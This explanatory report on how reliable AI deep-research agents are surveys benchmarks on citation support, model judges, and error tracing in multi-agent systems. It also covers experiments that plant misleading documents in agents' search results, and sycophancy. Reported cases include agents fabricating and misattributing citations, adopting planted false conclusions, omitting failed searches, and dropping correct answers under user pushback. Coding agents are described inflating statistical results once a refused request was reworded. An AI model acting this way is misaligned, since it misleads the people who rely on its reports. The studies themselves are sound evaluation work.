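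The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions Onweller and colleagues describe. They publish the share of questions for which each model produced a cited report, and those shares include 83.3%, 93.3% and 96.7%. No whole number out of 130 gives these percentages, but 25, 28 and 29 out of 30 do. If each model answered only about 30 questions, small differences between models mean little.

Link validity can also vary widely between tests of the same model. Rao and colleagues found that 9.4% of the addresses Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave failed, while Onweller and colleagues found that only 1.1% did. Better models therefore cannot explain all of the improvement in link results in the newer study. The way each team collected the addresses probably explains some of the difference.

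### Why does DeepResearch Bench give higher figures?

Du and colleagues tested four agents on DeepResearch Bench in the first half of 2025, and their citation accuracy ranged from 78.0% to 90.2%. People often quote a range of 78% to 94%, which would make the figures above look far too pessimistic, but the 94% belongs to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a search tool, which is not an agent. Scores for the ordinary search models varied much more, and the lowest was 39.4%.

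Three of the four agents also appear in the August 2025 audit.

| Agent | Du and colleagues | Narayanan Venkit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 58.0% |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 50.3% |
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 79.1% |

Perplexity's and Gemini's scores fell by more than 30 points on the later test, while OpenAI's stayed level, which moved it from last to first. A harder test alone should have lowered all three scores, but OpenAI had moved its agent to a newer model between the tests, which may have offset the added difficulty. Whatever the reason, a board could not safely choose a product from either ranking.

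Much of the gap between DeepResearch Bench and the PwC test probably comes from how each counts cited statements. Du and colleagues had a model extract each statement and its cited web address, then merge statements that gave the same fact from the same page. Suppose a report on Poland contains this passage: "Pet ownership is rising. Most clinics are small. They buy through wholesalers. Sales of kits are growing 9% a year." A single citation follows the last sentence, and the cited page supports only that sentence. A grader that pairs the citation with the last sentence alone would record one supported statement out of one. The software that Onweller and colleagues used would apply the citation to all four sentences and record one out of four. Neither count is obviously wrong, because the report doesn't make clear which sentences the citation was meant to support.

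The two studies also used different standards of proof. Du and colleagues asked whether the page provides enough evidence for the statement. Onweller and colleagues had the judge check facts, numbers and dates, and counted doubtful cases as failures.

The results also depend on the questions asked. More than half of the questions in the August 2025 audit were about contested issues, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. An agent that accepts the premise of such a question may struggle to find pages that support it. Du and colleagues based their tasks on the topics of about 44,000 real research requests, so these tasks are probably closer to what a board would ask. The choice of questions cannot explain the low PwC figures, though, because some of the questions behind those figures came from Du and colleagues' set.

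Dead links explain only part of the gap between the DeepResearch Bench figures and those of Narayanan Venkit and colleagues. According to Rao and colleagues, the DeepResearch Bench figures assume that every cited page can be retrieved. If so, they are too high for any agent with many bad addresses. For example, if 81.4% of the citations from Gemini's agent hold up among pages that open, but 18.5% of its addresses fail, then only about 66% hold up overall (0.814 × 0.815). This estimate is rough because it assumes that failed addresses carry as many claims as working ones and had already failed at the time of the first test. But Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also left out the roughly 15% of sources that their software could not open. Counting those as failures would lower their figures too, so much of the gap would remain. In the PwC test, very few links failed.

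The strict tests seem more relevant to boards, because a director who relies on a number needs the cited page to contain that number. In both tests, more than a fifth of even the best system's citations failed. But one test used leading questions and the other did not test the products people buy, so a board cannot apply either rate directly to its own reports.

### How reliable are the model judges?

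Almost all of these figures rely on model judges, so their accuracy depends on how often those judges are wrong. Researchers have little choice but to use them, since the August 2025 audit alone required about 80,000 comparisons between statements and sources.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had people repeat 100 of the comparisons and found a correlation of 0.62 between their answers and the judge's, which the researchers describe as moderate. If "supported" and "not supported" were equally common, this would mean the people and the judge agreed about 81% of the time. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but did not publish a rate of agreement.

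Errors by the judge do not simply cancel out. Suppose that a share $p$ of an agent's citations are truly supported and the judge gets a share $e$ of cases wrong in each direction. The measured score $s$ is then

$$s = p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

With $e = 0.15$, an agent with $p = 0.90$ scores 78%, and one with $p = 0.30$ scores 36%. Random errors pull every score towards 50%, which makes good agents look worse and bad agents look better. Some of the low support figures may therefore understate the best systems. But real errors are unlikely to be this even, and a judge that marks every doubtful case as a failure would lower all the scores.

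A judge might also favour systems from its own model family. This may have shifted some of the scores, but it doesn't explain the rankings. GPT-5 was the judge in the August 2025 audit, and OpenAI's agent running on GPT-5 came first, but GPT-5 with ordinary search had the lowest citation accuracy of any system. Du and colleagues used a Gemini model to check citations, and Gemini's agent finished third of four.

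### How good are the reports as a whole?

A report can have perfect citations and still leave out an important point, so some benchmarks grade the whole report against a list of requirements. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) graded three agents this way. Most of the team works at Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluation services to AI developers.

They had people write 101 research requests and 2,593 criteria, or about 26 per request. Each criterion has a weight $w$ between −5 and 5, with negative weights for faults. A judge gives it a mark $m$ of 1 if the report meets it, 0.5 if the report partly meets it and 0 if not. The score is

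$$S = \frac{\sum w\,m}{\sum_{w>0} w}$$

In one of their examples, a report addresses whether social media has done more good than harm. It earns 5 points for covering at least five areas of society and misses 3 points because it doesn't mention regulation. It also partly commits a fault worth −4 points, making sweeping claims about mental health without citations. If the judge can give half marks, the report scores (5 − 2)/8, or 37.5%. If the judge must choose between yes and no, the partial fault counts as a no and the same report scores 5/8, or 62.5%.

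With half marks allowed, Gemini's agent averaged 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. With yes-or-no marking, the averages fell to 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7%. The judges' agreement with human graders was 0.72 to 0.76 under yes-or-no marking and 0.53 to 0.57 with half marks, where 1 is perfect agreement. The lower scores are therefore probably more trustworthy.

Sharma and colleagues attribute 45% to 50% of the failures to agents either missing requirements that the request implied but did not state, or failing to combine information from several sources. An implied requirement is something a well-informed person would expect without asking, such as side effects in a report on a medical treatment. The wholesaler's exclusive contract in the Polish example would be one.

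Only about 12 of the 101 requests concern business planning, and there is no separate category for finance or law. The people who wrote the criteria had strong scientific or technical backgrounds and stuck to subjects they knew, but they were not necessarily specialists in them. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would handle a lending or legal question, such as one about a debt covenant.

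DRACO, a benchmark from February 2026, comes closer to professional work. Its 100 tasks span ten fields, including law, and are drawn from what people had asked Perplexity. Two of Perplexity's founders co-wrote the paper, so a vendor designed a test for its own kind of product. Rao and colleagues report that the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy, the weakest areas. The marking schemes for law and medicine carried the heaviest penalties, which reflects how serious the designers considered errors in those fields, not necessarily how often agents made them.

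The overall scores from DeepResearch Bench are easy to misread. Sharma and colleagues mention that leading systems score below 50% on it, as further evidence that agents perform poorly. But Du and colleagues calculate the score by comparing each report with a reference report:

$$S_{\text{final}} = \frac{S_{\text{report}}}{S_{\text{report}} + S_{\text{reference}}}$$

A score of 50% means that the report and the reference are equally good. Gemini's agent scored 48.9%, so its report earned about 96% of the reference's marks. This is less impressive because Gemini's agent also wrote the references and a Gemini model did the judging. Du and colleagues did find that their scores correlated with those of human experts, but the scores measure how close a report comes to Gemini's work, not how well it meets a board's needs.

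*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) introduces FINDER, which tightens the wording of the same 100 tasks and adds checklists to make the grading more precise. Another benchmark, LiveResearchBench, uses criteria that a model drafted and people reviewed. Sharma and colleagues report that the leading systems on LiveResearchBench score below 74%. Their own top score is 67.7%, but the two numbers measure different things, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

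None of these percentages measures how much of a report is true. An agent that scored 68% might have got every fact right but left out a third of what the reader needed, or it might have covered everything but made a serious error.

### Have newer models improved?

The newest models tested on whether their citations support their statements are those in the PwC test, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *DRBench Pro*, a benchmark for professional research, was published in November 2026 but still includes comparisons between OpenAI's older o3 Deep Research and agents from Perplexity and Qwen. None of these studies reports results for a model released since September 2026, so they cannot show how accurate the latest agents are.

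The PwC results don't show steady progress in citation support from one model version to the next, though the latest models may well do better on link validity and general ability. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%, well below its predecessor's 76.8%, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, down from 58.8% for GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet rose from 51.8% to 58.7% between versions 4.5 and 4.6. With perhaps 30 questions per model, some of these changes could be chance. A vendor who claims that a new version has solved the problem of poor citation support should be able to produce a test of that version.

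### What do these rates mean for a recommendation?

A board rarely acts on a single claim. Suppose the recommendation to enter Poland rests on five claims: the size of the market, its growth, the time needed for a licence, the strength of competitors and access to a wholesaler. If each claim is supported with probability $p$, and the claims are independent of one another, the probability that all five are supported is

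$$P(\text{all five}) = p^5$$

For $p = 0.95$ this is 77%, and for $p = 0.77$, about the best result in the PwC test, it is 27%. About 95% of the links open, so a reader who judges the report by its links might assume the figure is roughly 77% and think the recommendation is almost three times as well supported as it is.

The simple calculation assumes that the claims are independent, which is probably false here. If the market size, growth and competitor claims all come from the same market study, and the agent misread which region the study covers, all three will be unsupported. If the agent read the study correctly, all three will probably be supported. This clustering raises the probability that all five claims are supported. In the extreme case, where the claims are either all supported or all unsupported, that probability is $p$, or 77% instead of 27%.

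Claims can also fail separately, which makes it less likely that all of them hold. Without any assumption about how the claims are related, the probability that all five hold is between 75% and 95% when $p = 0.95$, and between 0% and 77% when $p = 0.77$. The expected number of unsupported claims is the same whether or not the claims are independent. At $p = 0.77$, it is 5 × 0.23 = 1.15 per recommendation.

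The benchmark rate is also an average over all the sentences in a report, including easy ones such as the population of Poland. The five claims the recommendation depends on may be harder, since figures for a small market are scarcer than population statistics. The 27% is an estimate of how often a director who checked all five citations would find nothing wrong. It is not the chance that entering Poland is a good idea, because an unsupported claim can still be true and a recommendation can still be good if one of its claims is wrong.

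## Where do the errors come from?

A false statement can enter a report at any step, from reading the question to writing the last paragraph. The evidence so far suggests that agents summarise single pages fairly well and make more mistakes when they combine several pages or assemble the final report. An agent that does every step properly can still be wrong if its source is wrong.

In the Polish example, the agent reported that Polish vets spend €40 million a year on diagnostic kits, but the figure covered all of central Europe. A director sees only the finished sentence, but the mistake could have happened at several points.

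| Step | What might have gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Reading the question | The agent drops "in Poland" and researches the regional market |
| Planning the search | It searches only in English and never finds the Polish trade statistics |
| Choosing a source | It relies on a blog that had already mislabelled the regional figure |
| Taking notes | It copies "€40 million" from a regional study and leaves out the region |
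| Combining the notes | It merges the regional figure with a note about Polish clinics |
| Placing the citation | It cites a page that does not contain the figure at all |

The last mistake would not make the claim false, but it would make the error harder to find.

Some of these losses are invisible to the reader. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research system that small groups can run themselves, gives the example of a screening step that reads about 100 abstracts at once. If the screener wrongly discards the paper that contains the answer, the report omits the answer with no sign that it is missing.

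### What DeepHalluBench finds at each stage

Most tests grade only the finished report, so they cannot show which step failed. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined the whole process using DeepHalluBench, a benchmark first released in January 2026. Each agent displays a record of its work in its web interface. The researchers collected these records and split them into individual claims and actions. They also split each user's question into individual requirements, so that software could check each claim, action and requirement separately.

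At the planning stage, the software checks for requirements that the agent neglected and actions based on a misreading of the question. At the summarising stage, it compares each claim in the report with the cited page and, if that page doesn't support the claim, with everything else the agent retrieved. Zhan and colleagues call a claim "misattributed" if only an uncited page supports it and "fabricated" if no retrieved page does. They also measure how much useful evidence the agent found but didn't use, and how often it planned a new step based on an earlier false claim.

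| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Useful evidence ignored (0–100) | Requirements neglected | Steps based on an earlier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 28 | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 31 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 39 | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 24 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 48 | not visible | not visible |
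| Salesforce (open source) | 10.6% | 21.4% | 10 | 28.5% | 0.9% |

Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the 100 questions because two other agents had done badly on them, and wrote the other 25 to have no answer, so these error rates do not represent ordinary use. The columns count different things, so they do not show which stage causes the most errors. A claim counted as "fabricated" might have come from a page the agent read but did not display.

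When planning, agents seldom misread the question (0.4% to 3.9% of actions). More often they ignored part of it, such as "full-time" in a request to find full-time jobs. A board that asked about diagnostic kits for pets might get a well-sourced report on kits for all animals.

The score for ignored evidence is harder to interpret. The software groups similar passages and ranks the groups by relevance. For each ignored group $c$ it then calculates a penalty

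$$P_c = \frac{S_c \times N_c}{R_c}$$

where $S_c$ is the number of passages in the group, $R_c$ is its rank and $N_c$ is the number of less relevant groups that the agent did use. An agent that ignored the second-ranked group, with four passages, while using three less relevant groups would incur a penalty of 4 × 3 / 2 = 6. If the group had contained a single passage, the penalty would have been 1.5. The score therefore treats evidence as less important when it appears only once, but the one page that mentions the wholesaler's exclusive contract could be the most important page in the Polish report.

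The 25 unanswerable questions test whether an agent will report that it found nothing. Gemini correctly rejected none of them, Grok 8%, OpenAI 28% and Perplexity 32%. Qwen and Salesforce rejected 72% and 80%, but they also failed to answer any of the 25 comparable questions that did have answers, so they may just have given up easily.

Zhan and colleagues also argue that early errors cascade through the research. In Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to later errors occurred in the first third of the process. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because early errors have more time to cause others. If errors were spread evenly across the process and paired at random, the earlier error in each pair would fall in the first third about 56% of the time (1 − (2/3)²).

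### Which agent introduces the error?

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three multi-agent systems: MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q. These were the three highest-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026, and the researchers ran each on 20 of the benchmark's questions.

The method tests each agent only against the material it received. If a note-taker invents a figure and the orchestrator copies the figure and its citation faithfully, the method attributes the error to the note-taker.

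The tracing starts from a sentence in the final report that its citations do not support. A model judge looks for passages in the orchestrator's input that support the sentence. If the passages do not fully support it, the orchestrator has hallucinated, meaning it added something with no basis in its material. If they do, the judge checks whether the orchestrator relied on uncited material, dropped the citation or cited only some of the sources it needed. If the judge finds none of these errors, it repeats the process on the agent that wrote the supporting passage.

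| System | Orchestrator's model | Sentences their citations support | Errors that began at the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | GPT-5.2 | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | GPT-5 | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | gpt-oss-20b | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began at the orchestrator. About 31% of AI-Q's errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes. The split was almost the same for the errors that began at the orchestrator.

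Yet AI-Q's orchestrator was much more accurate than the "researcher" agents that write its notes. Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from each agent and found mistakes in 30.9% of the orchestrator's and 70.8% of the researchers'. Many of the researchers' mistakes presumably never reached the report. The tracing method also overstates the orchestrator's share of the errors, because it works backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. A perfect orchestrator would therefore probably have prevented fewer than 84.7% of the errors.

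The sampled sentences also show where mistakes enter the notes. Agents that summarised one page at a time made fewer mistakes, which appeared in 0.9% of the sentences in MS-Agent's summaries and 14.9% of those in TrajectoryKit's. AI-Q's search tool summarises several pages together, and 62.0% of the sentences in its summaries contained a mistake. The choice of model also matters. AI-Q's researcher agents ran on a much smaller model than its orchestrator, so a commercial product that uses a strong model throughout might fail in different places.

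One of the traced errors could easily have reached a board of pension trustees. A researcher agent wrote that large public-pension investors hold 6% to 7% of their assets in infrastructure, and cited an OECD report. The figures came from other documents, and the OECD report did not support them. The orchestrator copied the sentence and the citation into the final report, where the claim looked like a finding from a respected institution.

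In another case, a research agent invented a procedure for scheduling cloud computing capacity, including commands to type. The orchestrator condensed it into a vague sentence about "managed capabilities" and kept the link to the official documentation. An engineer might have noticed that the commands don't exist, but the summary gives a reader very little to check.

TrajectoryKit's orchestrator repeatedly attached precise, invented statistics to real sources. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a general measure of quality, so a polished report is not good evidence that its numbers come from the sources it cites.

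All of these percentages depend on the model judge, which chose the same label as human annotators for 76% of 50 test sentences. The broad contrast between the systems is probably real, but small differences could come from the judge.

### Two simple repairs

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q separately, each on 50 questions. The first gave the orchestrator raw extracts from the cited pages instead of the researchers' notes. The second added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions, telling it not to use information without a citation.

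| Version of AI-Q | Sentences their citations support | Citations that support their sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Raw extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Instruction not to use uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Neither change noticeably affected the overall quality of the reports. Hirsch and colleagues call the gains in the first column substantial, but each figure in that column has a standard error of three to four points, so a gain of five points could be due to chance. The improvement in the second column from using raw extracts is more convincing.

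The added instruction was about citations and, as might be expected, it seems to have reduced citation errors more than factual ones. The orchestrator's share of errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, while hallucinations rose from 30% to 40% of the orchestrator's errors. Combined with the table, these shares suggest that the orchestrator hallucinated in about 9% of sentences that needed a citation, both before (35.5% × 0.847 × 0.30) and after (30.4% × 0.770 × 0.40). This estimate is rough because the original shares came from 20 questions and the table covers 50.

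### Does more research make a report less accurate?

Onweller and colleagues found that when an agent searched more, its citations became less likely to support its claims. They ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with limits from 2 to 150 tool calls, where a tool call is one use of a tool such as web search.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
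| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper's main finding is that accuracy fell by about 42% on average as the limit rose from 2 to 150 calls. That figure is in percentage points and averages falls of 61.9 points for GPT-5.4 and 22.1 for Claude Opus 4.6. Relative to their starting scores, GPT-5.4 lost 79% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 28%. The average describes neither model well. Most of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150, while Claude's score hardly changed after 50.

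Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, since a model that merges more passages has more chances to mix them up. The high error rate in AI-Q's multi-page summaries fits this explanation, as does what Zhan and colleagues call the "anchor effect". In their study, agents used much less of what they retrieved late in the process, even when it was more relevant than what they had found earlier.

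There are other possible explanations as well. A report written after two tool calls probably makes fewer and simpler claims, and simple claims are easier to support. Onweller and colleagues do not give the number of claims at each limit, and a score of 78.6% could come from as few as 14 claims and a score of 80.0% from as few as 5. The way their software handles uncited sentences could also penalise longer reports.

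Even if the decline is real, it doesn't mean boards should ask for less research. An agent limited to two tool calls might cite its sources well but never find the wholesaler's contract.

### What happens when a source is false?

The errors described so far were made by the agents themselves. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, published in July 2026, Pengyu Zhu and colleagues tested what happens when an agent finds a credible-looking document that is wrong. They gave 100 research tasks to two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. For each task, they chose a false conclusion and placed documents supporting it among the agent's search results. They counted a failure only if the agent endorsed the false conclusion in its final report.

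The agents adopted the false conclusion in an average of 54.7% of reports with a misleading document and 0% without one. The conclusions were too specific for an agent to reach by accident, so the 0% does not show that the agents were otherwise accurate. The 54.7% is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice, since real misleading pages rarely address the user's exact question.

The agents adopted the false conclusion about twice as often when the documents appeared just before the agent wrote its report (85.5% of reports) as when they appeared in the first search (40.5%) or during the research (44.2%). This experiment used up to three documents, so these figures should not be compared with the 54.7% from a single document. An agent may still find evidence against a false claim it sees early, but it has little opportunity to do so when the claim appears at the end.

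A document's format also affected how often it misled the agents. When documents gave the same false conclusion, those that looked like research papers misled the agents in 61.0% of reports, compared with 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. A document's position in the search results made almost no difference. The effect of format is worrying for boards because consultants' marketing papers often look like research.

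Google's commercial agent was vulnerable too. Zhu and colleagues supplied the documents through its feature for adding local sources, as a director might upload a consultant's report with a question, and left its web search on. Gemini's agent adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. It was much better at discounting weak sources. When the three documents came from low-authority publishers, it adopted the false conclusion in only 8% of reports.

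Five models with web search, including the three that ran the open-source agents, had classified every document in the experiment as misleading when classification was their only task. But Zhu and colleagues had discarded any document that a model failed to catch, so the experiment did not test subtler errors. It does show that during a long research task, an agent may not use an ability its model has.

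The team tested two defences on DeerFlow. One was an instruction to treat information as unverified until a primary source or independent sources confirmed it. The other was a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim.

| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion, across three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction before the research | 37–57% |
| Checking agent afterwards | 20–58% |
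| Both | 15–62% |

Each defence helped, but the results varied a lot by model. For Intern-S1-Pro, using both gave 62%, slightly worse than using either alone. The checking agent searched the same collection of sources as the first agent, so it could find the false documents again and treat them as confirmation.

### Why repetition is not confirmation

Suppose an agent finds five articles saying the Polish market is growing 9% a year and one page from the statistics office that gives 2%. If all five articles took the figure from the same press release, which may be wrong, they amount to one piece of evidence, even though five against one looks persuasive. EY's loyalty-points figure seems to have spread in a similar way.

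Journalists have long required two sources for a story. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out that the two sources must be independent. A story that fifty newspapers take from one news agency still has only one source.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a standard formula for how much overlapping sources are worth. Suppose that $k$ sources each estimate the same number, that their errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

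$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,[1 + (k-1)\rho]$$

With $n$ fully independent sources it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that the $k$ overlapping ones are worth:

$$n = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Five articles count as five sources if they are independent ($\rho = 0$), but as only one if they are copies ($\rho = 1$). If they overlap heavily ($\rho = 0.9$), they count as about 1.1. Adding more articles would barely help, because the effective number of sources can never exceed $1/\rho$.

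It is less clear whether repetition sways the agents themselves. Zhan and colleagues think it does. Among the most relevant evidence, agents ignored 83.6% of the small groups of similar passages and 74.4% of the large ones. But this gap might come from the counting method rather than a preference for repeated evidence. The study counts a group as used if the agent used any passage in it, so larger groups have more chances to be counted as used. An agent that picked passages at random and ignored 83.6% of single passages would ignore only about 70% of pairs (0.836²).

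Other results are mixed. In the misleading-document study, increasing the number of documents from one to five raised the open-source agents' rate only from 54.7% to 58.3%, while Gemini's roughly doubled. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) found that giving small models several copies or paraphrases of the same document mostly did not make their answers more correct. This is expected, since a copy adds no information. However, *Copies Are Not Confirmations* describes an experiment in which repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse models' usual preference for institutional sources.

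Software cannot easily remove the duplicates. In the same paper's tests, tools that measure how similar two texts are rated independent reports of an event as nearly as similar to the original as rewritten copies were. A filter that removed the copies would probably remove much of the real confirmation too.

Another common remedy, telling the model to count each source only once, can also discard real evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* includes cases in which three reports share a source label but have independent errors. The statistics office, for instance, might publish one growth figure from a survey of vets and another from tax records. Both carry the office's name, but the second is a real check on the first. In the paper's cases, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol answered essentially as if they had read only the first report.

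## Do agents give a balanced and candid account?

Agents often present only one side of a contested question, and the wording of the question can determine which side. In a test from August 2025, five of six agents gave one-sided answers more than half the time. Newer models seem to report their own work more honestly, including when a search fails, but most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them.

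### How an accurate report can mislead

Suppose the British maker of veterinary kits cannot use the largest Polish wholesaler and considers buying a small Polish distributor instead. An agent reports that the distributor's sales rose 12% last year, that it supplies 140 clinics, that its dependence on large customers is "moderate" and that a search found no lawsuits against it. The figures are right and appear on the cited pages.

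The report leaves out that one chain of clinics accounts for 40% of sales and is building its own warehouse. The word "moderate" understates this. The agent found no lawsuits because the Polish court register failed to load, but it did not mention the failure. A director could check every citation without finding an error, and the board would still have a false picture of the company.

At least one developer, Anthropic, counts creating false impressions through framing as dishonesty, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an independent summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), a paper on how AI systems write up statistics, measures changes in factual claims separately from changes in tone. Boards could make the same distinction, because comparing a report with its sources will catch an altered sales figure but probably won't catch a misleading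 description such as "moderate".

### One-sided answers and overconfident ones

The main evidence about balance comes from the 168 debate questions in the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues. They took the questions from ProCon, a nonpartisan website that sets out the arguments on contested issues. A model judge sorted the statements in each answer by whether they agreed with the slant of the question, disagreed with it or were neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement that agreed and one that disagreed.

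The judge also rated how confident the wording sounded, from 1 to 5. An answer counted as overconfident if it was one-sided and scored 5. On a sample of 100 answers, the judge's confidence ratings correlated with human annotators' at 0.72.

The audit covered both the ordinary search tool and the research agent of four companies.

| Company | One-sided: search | One-sided: agent | Overconfident: search | Overconfident: agent |
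|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (both on GPT-5) | 69.7% | 54.7% | 16.4% | 15.2% |
| Perplexity | 83.4% | 63.1% | 81.6% | 5.6% |
| You.com | 51.6% | 63.1% | 19.4% | 19.6% |
| Microsoft | 48.7% | 94.8% | 29.5% | 0.0% |

Google's agent, which had no search tool in the test, gave one-sided answers to 80.1% of the questions and overconfident answers to 11.2%.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues conclude that agents reduce overconfidence but remain one-sided. The finding of one-sidedness is well supported, but overconfidence fell sharply at only two of the four companies, Perplexity and Microsoft, and hardly changed at OpenAI and You.com. OpenAI's older search tool, running on GPT-4.5, was overconfident on 70.7% of the questions, so most of OpenAI's improvement over that tool seems to have come from the newer model rather than from deep research.

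Agents that were less overconfident still gave one-sided answers, because an agent can sound less certain without adding any opposing evidence. Perplexity's search tool used the most confident wording in 98% of its one-sided answers. Its agent did so in only 9%, but still gave one side on most questions. Microsoft's agent was never overconfident by this measure but was one-sided nearly every time. An agent can also easily avoid being counted as overconfident, because an answer rated 4, or "confident", does not count however much it leaves out. Cautious wording could even make a one-sided report more misleading to a board, because it suggests that the agent has weighed the alternatives.

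The test for one-sidedness is similarly lenient, because an answer needs only one opposing sentence to pass. Answers from OpenAI's agent averaged 142 statements. If one statement in 100 went against the rest, and such statements were scattered at random, only about 24% of answers that long would contain none ($0.99^{142} \approx 0.24$). In the audit, 54.7% of the agent's answers to debate questions contained none. The comparison is rough, since the average length covers all 303 questions in the audit, not just the debate questions.

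However, a one-sided answer is not always bad. An answer would count as one-sided if it consistently rejected the premise that alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, or if it contained only neutral statements. The percentages therefore don't show how often the agents went along with the question's slant. And if the evidence strongly favoured one side, an answer with one sentence on each would be of little use to a board.

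The sixth agent, You.com's ARI, gave no one-sided answers. But it had the lowest citation accuracy of the six, so a balanced report may still be poorly sourced.

### "Build the case for" and "should we"

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also asked OpenAI's agent two opposite questions: "why should we ban bottled water?" and "why should we not ban bottled water?" Each time, it mostly gave reasons for the position implied by the question. They call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's apparent view.

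That criticism seems a little unfair, because someone who asks why they should do something has asked for reasons to do it, and an agent that supplies them is following instructions. The evidence is also only one pair of questions. But the effect on a reader is the same whether the cause is flattery or obedience, and executives often word their requests this way. The table shows how two requests about the Polish distributor might lead to different reports.

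| | "Build the case for this acquisition" | "Should we make this acquisition?" |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent searches for | Growth, cost savings, similar deals that worked | The same, plus debts, departing customers, failed deals and other targets |
| How it treats the clinic chain's new warehouse | Omits it, or calls it a chance to diversify | Counts it against the deal |
| When the conclusion is settled | Before the research | After the research |

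Both reports could have perfect citations. Asking an agent to "build the case" is legitimate, much like asking a lawyer to argue for a client, as long as the reader knows that was the request. The danger is that an executive pastes the result into the board pack under the heading "Acquisition analysis", and directors read a one-sided argument as a balanced assessment.

### Sycophancy when the question looks neutral

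Even the question "Should we make this acquisition?" is not neutral if the user has already revealed which answer they want. *SWAY* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy, describes controlled experiments in which statements drew much more sycophancy than questions, and first-person wording increased it further. If that pattern holds, "I think we should buy the distributor" would get a more agreeable response than "Should the company buy the distributor?"

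None of the experiments with published numbers involved an acquisition, but several tested factual questions. The most-quoted figures come from Fanous and colleagues' 2025 study of medical and mathematical questions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that models in that study behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases, and that in 14.7% they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user disagreed. The 14.7% is more worrying for a board, because the larger figure also includes cases where the model dropped a wrong answer, which is useful even if done for a bad reason. *SWAY* adds that objections citing a source were the most likely to change an answer in that study. An executive who replies "but the consultant's report says the market is growing" would be making that kind of objection.

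*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small open models on multiple-choice questions. When the user stated a wrong opinion, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer on 32.8% of the questions. When the user objected without offering an alternative, it changed its answer on 38.6%, compared with 10.7% for Mistral-7B and 0.8% for Gemma-2-9B. These models are much smaller than those used in commercial agents. The 32.8% is also a high estimate, because a question counted if any of the wrong opinions changed the answer. Still, the range from 0.8% to 38.6% suggests that sycophancy depends heavily on the model, so a result for one product is weak evidence about another.

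Some of these changes may have nothing to do with pleasing the user, because a model can give a different answer when asked again. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) controls for this by running each conversation a second time without the objection. If a model changed 30% of its answers after an objection and 12% without one, the objection would account for 18 percentage points.

A model that refuses an improper request can also comply when the request is worded differently. *Reporting Under Pressure* describes an experiment in which two coding agents analysed four published political science datasets that showed little or no effect. When researchers asked directly for statistically significant results, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct. When the researchers described the same exercise as reporting uncertainty, the agents tried one statistical model after another and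 produced inflated results. The inflation was greater where the research design left more choices open. A financial forecast also leaves many choices open, such as the discount rate and the years to include, so a request to "explore the range of reasonable assumptions" could similarly inflate the valuation of the Polish distributor.

Even rewording a question from positive to negative can change a model's answer. *Reporting Under Pressure* describes another experiment in which researchers put the same content to 14 model judges in both forms, and some judges were inconsistent as much as 66% of the time. The business equivalent would be asking whether the distributor's debt is manageable, then asking whether it is unmanageable, and getting "yes" to both.

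### When should an agent change its answer?

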